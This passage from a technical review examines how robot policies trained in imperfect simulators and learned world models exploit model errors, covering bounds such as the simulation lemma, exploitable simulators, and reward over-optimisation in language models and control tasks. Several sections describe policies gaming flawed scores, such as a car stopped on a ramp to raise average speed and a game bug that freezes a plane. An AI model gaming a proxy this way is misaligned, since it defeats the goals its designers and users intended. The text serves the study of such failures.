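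Suppose that all the policies are equally good and that the simulator scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation s. On average, the simulator overestimates the best-scoring policy by 0.85s when there are three policies, 1.54s when there are ten, and about 2.5s when there are a hundred. The overestimate keeps growing as the number of policies grows, but more and more slowly.

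In this example the selection does no harm, because all the policies are equally good. The chosen policy just performs worse than estimated. When the true values differ, large differences reduce the effect. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. At Δ = 1, the truly best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 for this overestimate.) At Δ = 3, these figures are 98 per cent and 0.07.

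Selection does more damage when some policies' scores are much less reliable than others'. Suppose a cautious gait has a real return of 1 and the simulator scores it exactly. Nine unusual gaits each have a real return of 0, and their scores have independent errors of standard deviation 1. At least one of the nine scores above 1 about 79 per cent of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring gait then loses one point of real return. A world model fitted to recordings of the cautious gait could produce this pattern of errors.

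Errors in a simulator are rarely independent, however. Two similar gaits step on the same simulated floor, so excess grip raises both scores. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the overestimate, which disappears when the errors are perfectly correlated and of equal size. The figures of 1.5s and 2.5s therefore don't apply directly to a hundred slight variations of one policy, and are more relevant to policies that differ enough to rely on different parts of the simulated physics.

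Optimising a policy in simulation can give an optimistically biased return even when the simulator's constants are right on average. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a policy trained to maximise its average return over n simulators with randomly drawn constants, such as friction. On average, the best policy for those n simulators has a return on them at least as high as the best average return any policy can achieve over all possible draws.

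### What gradients add

Random search finds a favourable error only by chance, whereas the gradient contains the direction in which the error grows. If a policy has 10,000 parameters and the error changes by 0.01 per unit change in any one of them, changing every parameter by 0.01 in its favourable direction raises the error by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel, and the error changes by only about 0.01. The best of a hundred such changes raises the error by only about 0.025.

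A gradient finds real improvements as efficiently as it finds errors, so this calculation doesn't mean that gradients favour errors. Evolutionary search exploited errors in the Khepera simulator and the fireball game without using gradients, but gradients can lead the optimiser to the same errors in fewer updates.

Gradients add one source of error that sampled scores lack. They depend on the derivatives of the simulated physics, but the usual training loss for a world model measures only the error in its predictions. If a prediction is off by 0.001 · sin(1000a), where a is the action, the predicted state is wrong by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a can be wrong by as much as 1.

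*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of searching a learned model for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, rather than fine-tuning a policy. The researchers ran the resulting actions in the simulator that stood in for reality. One search used gradients through the model. The other used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next batch around them.

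On 50 test problems in a simulated maze, the gradient search lowered the predicted distance to the goal but not the actual distance, and the gap between them grew during the search. CEM left almost no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradients lead smoothly into states missing from the training data, and that the learned model has poor local minima where its predictions are wrong. Missing data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because retraining the model on the outcomes of gradient-based plans did not close the gap. Training that smoothed the model's response to actions did reduce it.

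Sampling is not always safe, however. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM for longer on several learned models, including the one Agrawal and colleagues used, and executed its plan after every iteration. In a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, the plan's success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The model had learned from mislabelled positions and underestimated by half how far each action moves the agent, and the failing plans used actions that were too large.

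In a maze task with the same family of models, CEM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. The robustness that Agrawal and colleagues observed in a maze may therefore depend as much on the task as on the search method.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the selection was based on error by running 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and comparing their predicted and actual costs. At iteration 10 of the door task, on average 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By iteration 20, only 44 per cent was. Similarly, in the example with t, error makes up a growing share of the simulated slope as the search continues. Both studies tested planning in learned models, so neither measures how quickly a sequence-model policy would exploit a simulator during fine-tuning.

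### How far simulated and real returns can differ

The error in the return comes from errors in single steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) unrolls the difference between the two returns into a sum over a real run. Let V̂(s) be the simulated return from state s onwards. If the simulator has the correct reward, then

J − Ĵ = average of Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ [V̂(real next state) − V̂(simulated next state)].

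The simulated return is too high if the simulator tends to predict next states that are more valuable than the real ones. On the floor with too much grip, the simulated foot holds and the robot stays upright and keeps moving fast, which is a valuable state, while the real foot slips. Even a large mistake in the predicted state adds nothing to the error in the return if it doesn't change V̂.

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this relation into a bound. It measures the model error by total variation distance, the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. If a foot slips 30 per cent of the time in reality and 20 per cent in the simulator, the distance is 0.1. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) bounds the gap, for rewards between 0 and 1, by

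2γ/(1 − γ)² × average model error,

where the average covers the states and actions that the policy itself visits in the simulator. Changing the policy changes this average. A simulator can be accurate for the pretrained gait and inaccurate for the fine-tuned one, although no one has altered the simulator. For learned models, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with separate terms for the model's error on its data and for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

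Other versions use δ, the largest model error over all states and actions. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and assuming a correct reward between 0 and 1, the original bound is γδh². With δ = 0.05 and h = 100, it gives 495, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose. The usual proof allows the simulator to misplace another share δ of the probability at every step, and the total soon exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a bound of

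B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

or 83 in the same example. They prove that it can't be improved, using a case with two states. In reality the machine stays in a state that pays 1 per step, while in the simulator it falls with probability δ at each step into a state that pays nothing.

Each policy's error is at most B in size, so the error can grow by at most 2B during fine-tuning, and a simulated gain of more than 2B would guarantee a real gain. By the same reasoning, as Lobel and Parr show, a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most 2B. These guarantees require a very accurate simulator when the horizon is long. At h = 100, even δ = 0.01 gives a B of about 50, so 2B is about as large as the highest possible return.

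### When the simulator ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies when a simulator ranks a worse policy above a better one, which a bound on the simulator's error doesn't show. It calls a simulator exploitable if there is a *reversed pair*, meaning two policies where one has the higher simulated return and the other has the higher real return. In the example with t, the policies at t = 1 and t = 2 form such a pair, because their real returns are 1 and 0 but their simulated returns are 1.5 and 2. This definition depends only on how policies are ranked, so even a very accurate simulator can be exploitable, and one that overestimates every return may not be.

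The paper's *local inversion lemma* connects the definition to gradients. If a small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, then taking a short step forwards and backwards along that change gives a reversed pair. For example, a step of 0.1 either way from t = 1.5 gives t = 1.4 and t = 1.6. From the first to the second, the real return falls from 0.84 to 0.64, while the simulated return rises from 1.82 to 1.92.

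With two or more parameters, some change raises the simulated return while lowering the real one, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction or one of them is zero. Suppose the real gradient is (1, 0) and the simulated gradient is (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. Moving along (−1, 2) lowers the real return and raises the simulated return, both at a rate of 1.

The main theorem extends this to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by a small enough amount. On such a set, reversed pairs are unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every pair of policies correctly or one of the two returns is the same for every policy.

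The proof considers how the real and simulated gradients can relate within the open subset:

- If they point in different directions at any policy, the local inversion lemma gives a reversed pair.
- If they point in the same direction everywhere in the subset, they must do so for all policies. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and functions of this kind are so rigid that their behaviour in a small region fixes their behaviour everywhere. The simulator then ranks all policies correctly.

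The problem remains when the search is restricted to good policies, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. The same reasoning applies to a small neighbourhood around a pretrained policy, although the reversals there may be tiny.

A finite set of policies, such as five saved versions of one policy, may contain no reversed pair. The paper does not establish which conditions would guarantee this. It also shows that the same theorem applies when the reward is wrong.

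### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the simulator. For such a pair, the errors of the two policies must differ by more than 2ε. Each error is at most B in size, so this is impossible when B is no larger than ε. Setting B = ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

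H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than H, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε. For a tolerance of 1, the formula for H becomes 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 therefore allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33. Substituting the first pair of values into the bound gives 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which matches the tolerance. At the walking robot's 50 actions per second, these horizons last about a fifth and two thirds of a second. A discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to 100 steps, would need a model error of about 0.0001.

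Making the simulator ten times as accurate therefore only triples the horizon, partly because the tolerance is fixed. A reversal of 1 is a larger share of a maximum return of 11 than of 33. If the engineer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum return, the same bound allows about 12 steps at a model error of 0.01 and about 112 at 0.001.

The limit applies to the discount factor. Shortening the gradient window, as SHAC does, leaves the effective horizon unchanged if γ stays the same.

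The formula describes the worst case. A simulator reaches it if it swaps the effects of two actions, one that keeps the machine in a state with a reward of 1 per step and one that risks a permanent fall into a state with no reward. If the risk is 0.01 per step and the horizon is 11, each policy has a return of 11 in one setting, simulation or reality, and 10 in the other. Less contrived errors can do far less harm. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and a horizon of 10, the model error was 0.81 and the formula's limit on the reversal was 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, with a model error of 0.64, the largest was 4.35 against a limit of 8.52.

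The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Total variation distance is a poor measure of accuracy for continuous states. If both the simulator and reality are deterministic, a predicted angle off by a thousandth of a degree counts as an entirely wrong state. The model error is then 1, and a tolerance of 1 allows a horizon of only two steps. Lobel and Parr cite related work that bounds the error over several steps for smooth dynamics, which may suit robots better.

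Even with finitely many states, δ is hard to measure because it is the largest error over all states and actions. One badly modelled contact can determine it, even when the average error on recorded data is low.

Sequence-model policies only partly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers policies that choose actions from the full current state, and a separate result covers policies that may also change with time. Policies usually read a history because some of the state is hidden, and the paper leaves such problems to future work. A neural network may also be unable to adjust the action probabilities in each state independently, in which case the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. The idea behind the local inversion lemma still works for the network's parameters, because it needs only a direction in which one return rises and the other falls.

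A reversed pair can exist without training ever reaching it. In the 45-degree example, the optimiser follows (1, 1) rather than (−1, 2), and each small step still raises the real return. In the example with t, an optimiser that starts at t = 0 and stops before t = 1 never makes the robot worse, even though the simulator ranks t = 2 above t = 1.

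## Wrong physics compared with a wrong reward

Much of what researchers know about optimising a flawed score comes from work on flawed rewards, such as the one in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Only some of the definitions, theorems and fitted curves from this work also apply to flawed simulators.

A policy's return depends on the reward and on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Then

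J = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a).

A wrong reward changes R, while wrong physics changes F. Suppose the walking robot earns 1 for each time step upright and 0 for each time step on the floor. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted visits to all states add up to 10.

| Gait | Real visits (upright, fallen) | Real return | Simulated visits (upright, fallen) | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8, 2 | 8 | 8, 2 | 8 |
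| Long push | 4, 6 | 4 | 9, 1 | 9 |

The reward is correct throughout, but the simulator still ranks the long push first because it has the wrong visit counts for that gait.

### Rewriting wrong physics as a wrong reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another under the first reward but lower under the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines an exploitable simulator the same way, with two sets of physics in place of two rewards.

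Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

Omitting the kitchen is harmless only because this robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores 0.5. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the scores rank these two policies in the wrong order. Such reversals are unavoidable on large policy sets, for both rewards and simulators. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not always lead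 to hacking.

Every case of simulator exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this by keeping the real physics and constructing a new reward. For each state and action, the new reward is the number of real visits by the policy that scores higher only in the simulator, minus the number by the other policy. In the gait example, a step upright earns 4 − 8 = −4 and a step on the floor earns 6 − 2 = 4. With real physics and this reward, the cautious gait scores 8 × (−4) + 2 × 4 = −24 and the long push scores 4 × (−4) + 6 × 4 = 8, so the long push scores higher, as it did in the simulator. The method works for any two policies whose ranking the simulator reverses, because the difference between their new scores is the sum of the squared differences in their real visit counts, which is always positive. Here it is 16 + 16 = 32.

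This construction proves that an equivalent wrong reward exists, but it is not a practical way to find errors. It needs the real visit counts, which the engineer does not have before testing the robot, and it reproduces the simulator's ranking of only one pair. The resulting reward function rewards the robot for lying on the floor, which a designer would notice at once. But the excess grip that caused the original problem doesn't appear in it, so inspecting the reward function would not reveal that error.

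A wrong reward cannot always be rewritten as wrong physics. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The true reward is 1 for each press of the left button, but the wrong reward is given for pressing the right one instead. One policy always presses left and another always presses right. The wrong reward reverses their ranking. No error in the physics could do this, because under the true reward the first policy earns 1 at every step and the second earns nothing, whatever state the machine enters next.

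### Choosing from a few policies

Fine-tuning often ends with a choice among a few saved versions of a policy. For a finite set like this, Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. Their proof starts with the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies swap places. The returns change continuously, so the two policies must tie before they swap. The reward at the first tie treats some policies as equal but reverses no pair.

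*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward that gives two policies the same return gives all of them the same return. Two points always lie on a line, so the result needs at least three policies.

The proof does not work for simulators. Reward values can be any numbers, so the true reward can always be changed gradually into its opposite. But transition probabilities must be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the return depends on them in a more complicated way. In some tasks, no change to the physics can produce a tie.

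The paper's example has two states and two actions. In each state, a different action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the machine is equally likely to start in either state. Three policies are available:

- One always takes the paying action, so it has the highest possible return in every simulator.
- One never takes it, so its return is always zero.
- One takes the same action in both states, so it earns something in one state and nothing in the other. Its return is always strictly between the other two.

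Every simulator, however inaccurate, therefore ranks these three policies in the same order, so no exploitation occurs and an engineer could safely use any simulator to choose among them. The example disproves only the general guarantee that every finite set of policies allows a simulator with a different but safe ranking. An engineer choosing among saved versions of a robot policy can't rely on the small number of candidates to make the simulator's ranking safe.

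### Over-optimisation in language models

In reward over-optimisation, the true score rises at first and then falls as optimisation keeps raising a proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by fine-tuning language models against *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The study used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then raised the proxy score either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest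 proxy score.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy's response probabilities with the original policy's. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the gold score with

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α governs the initial gain and β governs how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The real return in the earlier example, 2t − t², has the same form as this curve, with t in place of d, α = 2 and β = 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

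Larger proxy models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from fine-tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a safe value of d for one method is a poor guide for another.

Gao and colleagues also considered what simple random error would do. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would rise with the proxy score at a constant rate:

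Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It did fall in the experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. The same calculation applies to simulated and real returns. If the real return falls as the simulated one rises, something else must contribute, such as an error that grows as the policy changes.

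Later work extended these curves to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model also overoptimize. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods' results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

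Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. If K is not the limiting factor, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22 per cent. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of M, since a larger allowance risks over-optimisation. These results concern preference comparisons, and a world model's recorded transitions may follow a different law.

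### Wrong rewards in control tasks

Control tasks are closer to robot fine-tuning because each action changes later states. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests nine flawed rewards in simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. It varies the size of the policy networks by two to four orders of magnitude and measures both the flawed and the true reward.

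The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because most of the cars were on the motorway and kept moving fast, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

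Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more. However, their policies differed only fivefold in size (1.2 and 6 billion parameters) and were language models rather than controllers. Neither result shows whether a larger sequence-model policy on a robot would over-optimise more.

An experiment designed to study flawed rewards can also produce simulator exploitation. Pan and colleagues treated their simulators as reality, but in a version of Riverraid that rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, some policies triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. These policies earned a high reward without flying anywhere.

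*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the policy before fine-tuning. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In the traffic task, speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

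This table gives the median true rewards from their experiments, over five random seeds. Higher values are better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy without restraint | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |

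*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts any reversed pair as hacking. It suits fine-tuning because it depends on whether the robot became worse than it was before. However, it misses progress that is made and then lost during training. In the example with t, the policy at t = 1.5 does not count as hacking, although training had already passed the best policy.

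The mathematical guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their definition does not carry over to wrong physics. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Their theorem gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. If the reward is correct, r is 1 and the square root disappears, so the true gain must be at least as large as the proxy gain. In the example with two gaits, the reward is correct, yet moving from the cautious gait to the long push raises the simulated return by 1 and lowers the real one by 4. The theorem assumes that both returns share the same visit counts, which is exactly what a wrong simulator violates.

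The researchers studied a flawed reward in all of these experiments. Of the experiments described so far, Tian and colleagues' door task comes closest to showing an over-optimisation curve for flawed physics, although it tested planning rather than fine-tuning. The result supports the general pattern of a rise and a fall, but does not show that Gao and colleagues' formulas fit. It is still an assumption that those formulas, the logarithmic data law or the abrupt changes with network size apply to fine-tuning through a flawed simulator.

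### Learned rewards and learned physics together

Robot training increasingly uses learned rewards because it is hard to write a reward formula for a task such as fitting a nut onto a peg. Policies are known to exploit errors in learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that positioned itself between the camera and an object, which the learned reward model wrongly classified as grasping the object.

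In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent kind of reward. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, judged from video whether a simulated robot arm had completed a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Comparing its judgements with the benchmark's success signal revealed these false positives.

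Their remedy keeps the model and rewrites its instruction, using a few demonstrations to check for errors and giving false positives far more weight than missed successes. This improved learning in simulation, and they also used it to train a real arm to put a lid on a pot. In the simulated experiments, only the reward was learned, and the benchmark's physics was treated as correct.

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used learned models for both the predictions and the reward. It used reinforcement learning to train video world models that generate scenes of robots doing tasks, with general-purpose video scoring models as the reward. Some generated videos scored well because blur or shadow hid a physical mistake. Others contained almost no movement, simplified the background or broke physical laws. One video with an obscured view received 0.79 out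 of 1 for visual quality.

The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range and the videos improved little, so this was not a clear case of reward rising while task success did not. The policy being trained was the video generator itself, not a robot controller. The study does show how errors can combine when the physics predictor and the scorer are both learned. The scorer may fail to penalize an error in the predicted physics, and training can then reinforce that error.

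### Rescoring trajectories to find the cause

The formula for the return suggests a way to separate the two causes. The engineer records rollouts of the same policy in the simulator and on the real robot, from similar starting positions, then scores every rollout with both the training reward and a *trusted reward*. The trusted reward might be the distance walked, measured by motion capture, with falls counted by a person. It only has to score a limited number of rollouts, so it can be too slow or expensive to use in training.

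Suppose that all four average scores were 100 before fine-tuning. These invented results would then point to different causes:

| Cause | Simulated rollouts, training reward | Simulated rollouts, trusted reward | Real rollouts, training reward | Real rollouts, trusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | 180 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong reward | 180 | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Both | 180 | 120 | 110 | 60 |

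If the physics is wrong, the training reward and the trusted reward agree on every rollout, but simulated and real rollouts get different scores. If the reward is wrong, the robot behaves as the simulator predicts, and the trusted reward is low both in simulation and on the real robot. A real-world test that uses only the training reward would miss a wrong reward, because the score would rise from 100 to 180 on the real robot too.

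When both are wrong, the total gap between the first and last scores can be split in two:

(180 − 120) + (120 − 60) = 60 + 60.

The first bracket is the reward's error on simulated rollouts, and the second is the effect of the physics under the trusted reward. Using the training reward on real rollouts as the intermediate term instead gives 70 for the physics and 50 for the reward. Neither split is more correct, because the size of each error depends on the other. If the two splits differ a lot, the engineer should expect that repairing one part will change the effect of the other.

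The test requires both rewards to work on both kinds of rollout. A training reward may use contact forces that the simulator supplies but the real robot cannot measure, so the engineer must estimate them or leave out that score. Generated video may also not show the evidence a trusted judge needs, such as whether the gripper touched the object. Li, Lin and colleagues' revised reward gives no credit when an essential part of the task cannot be verified from the video. For rescoring, recording such cases separately is better, because a zero would not distinguish missing evidence from failure.

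## What happened when policies were trained in imperfect models

Few experiments have combined a sequence-model policy, gradients through the simulator and tests on a real machine. Most of the evidence comes from studies with one or two of these. Some of the policies in those studies failed as soon as they were used outside the simulator, while others improved.

### A simulator that almost never predicted a fall

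The Robotic World Model (RWM) is a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its recurrent network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later. The public release includes the code, one trained model and a 200-second recording of simulated walking. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model from these materials and tested whether policies trained in it could walk.

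The policies were trained with the developers' PPO code, so no gradients passed through the model. Singh does not state whether the policies took a history as input. Singh built a second simulator by hand in MuJoCo to stand in for reality. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 test episodes in this simulator, so a competent policy could walk there.

In a pilot, Singh trained policies in the released model and in three rebuilt ones.

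| Simulator used for training | Return in that simulator | Test episodes in MuJoCo that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% |
| First rebuilt model | 5.13 | 100% |
| Second rebuilt model | 3.95 | 100% |
| Third rebuilt model | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies with the highest simulated returns did worst in the test, but each return comes from a different simulator. The released model has five output heads that each predict the next state, and the training code subtracts a penalty from the reward when the heads disagree. The rebuilt models had one head and no penalty. The returns therefore aren't strictly comparable, and they don't show that any one simulator ranked two policies in the wrong order. Still, a policy that scores well in simulation and falls in every test has learned behaviour that works only in simulation.

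Singh traced the failure mainly to the recording. It contains 10,000 time steps of steady trotting with no falls, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. In simulation, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes, or about one, ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. Even when given the true history up to a fall in MuJoCo, the models predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases. A policy could therefore train with almost no penalty for losing its balance.

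In simulation, the failing policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. Only 12.8 per cent of the walking speeds and turning rates requested during training were close to any in the recording. The rebuilt models accurately predicted held-out parts of the recording, but those parts showed the same trot as the training data, so this check did not cover the states the policies reached.

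Singh tried two repairs, and both failed. The first was to rebuild the model from the same recording, with five heads and the penalty for disagreement. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every episode. Singh then trained new models on 6 million transitions from the MuJoCo robot, including random motion and the behaviour of earlier policies, many of which were poor. In one of these models, a policy's simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one over 2,000 updates. The policy had learned to end them immediately because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

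The size of the penalty was part of the problem. While the developers' policy walked, the heads of the released model disagreed by 0.46 on average, and those of the new models by 1.08 to 2.04. The same penalty weight therefore penalized walking at least twice as heavily in the new models. Even in the released model, disagreement indicated which predictions were worse but not the size of their errors. Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to match the typical error one step ahead, and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single weight suits a whole rollout.

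Singh also found two mistakes in the new models' training. The robot's measurements were badly scaled, and training covered only a tenth to a fifth of the data. The models' failure is therefore not good evidence that broader data can't help.

### More accurate simulators, worse policies

Singh next fine-tuned the released model, which served as the simulator, on data from the MuJoCo robot and saved copies along the way. Singh then trained 40 new policies, two or three in each of 18 copies, and tested them in MuJoCo.

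Each policy received a walking score between 0 and 1 for how closely the robot followed the requested speed and turning rate. Any time after a fall earned nothing. The developers' policy scored 0.942, standing still scored 0.069, and two policies trained in the unaltered released model scored 0.610 and 0.573. Singh had introduced this score after an earlier comparison of nine simulators, in which two sets of policies that never moved ranked third and fourth by ordinary return. A copy counted as failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

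All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the released model did, but 13 of them failed to produce policies that walked. Twenty optimiser steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure, as were 160 steps at a tenth of that rate. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

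A simulator that is accurate over a few steps can still be inaccurate over many, because it takes its own predictions, including their errors, as input. Only two of the 18 copies beat the released model after 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used to train policies. In a separate experiment on the original recording, Singh trained some models to predict each step from the true previous state and others on their own eight-step predictions. The first group had about 10 per cent less error than the second one step ahead, but five times as much after 368 steps.

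Long-range accuracy did not reliably identify the good simulators either. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with walking was 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.34 to 0.65. One of the models trained on 6 million transitions was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the developers' policy fell in 39 per cent of episodes inside it and in none inside the released model. All these accuracy figures use recorded commands, whereas a policy in training chooses its own commands.

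The best predictor of how well policies trained in a simulator would score on walking was a test of the developers' policy in that simulator. Singh measured how well the developers' policy followed its commands and how much the five heads disagreed. Both measures had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those scores, while ranking the simulators by eight-step accuracy partly reversed their order.

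This result is tentative because it came from a secondary analysis, and the main tests Singh had planned in advance were inconclusive. The method also requires a policy already known to work. All 19 simulators descended from the released model, so the test may only measure how far each one had moved away from it.

Singh does not know why more accurate copies gave worse policies. One untested possibility is that fine-tuning made the heads disagree more, so that the penalty discouraged walking. If so, part of the failure came from the penalty rather than from errors in the simulated physics.

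The audit has one author, no independent group has reproduced it, and nothing ran on a real robot. It covers only one robot trotting on flat ground. The policies were trained for only 500 updates, and in the comparison of nine simulators, even those that walked fell in 31 to 45 per cent of episodes. The audit gives good reason to distrust short-range accuracy as a check, but its support for any particular replacement is weaker.

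### Plans that worked only in the model

In earlier experiments with the fireball game from the first section, Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Sometimes a fireball that had begun to form disappeared. A gradient-free search found these movements. The controller was a single linear layer, but it read the memory of the recurrent world model, so it had direct information about the state it was manipulating.

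*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) showed how much worse the exploitation of model errors can become with gradients. The experiments passed gradients through a learned model to a sequence of planned actions. They trained no policy and used hand-written simulators in place of the real world.

Their first example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a recurrent model on data from a conventional controller, then used gradients to plan a rise in output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The reactor's behaviour differed greatly from the prediction, and its pressure exceeded the limit of 300 kilopascals. The conventional controller could make the same change in output, so the task was feasible.

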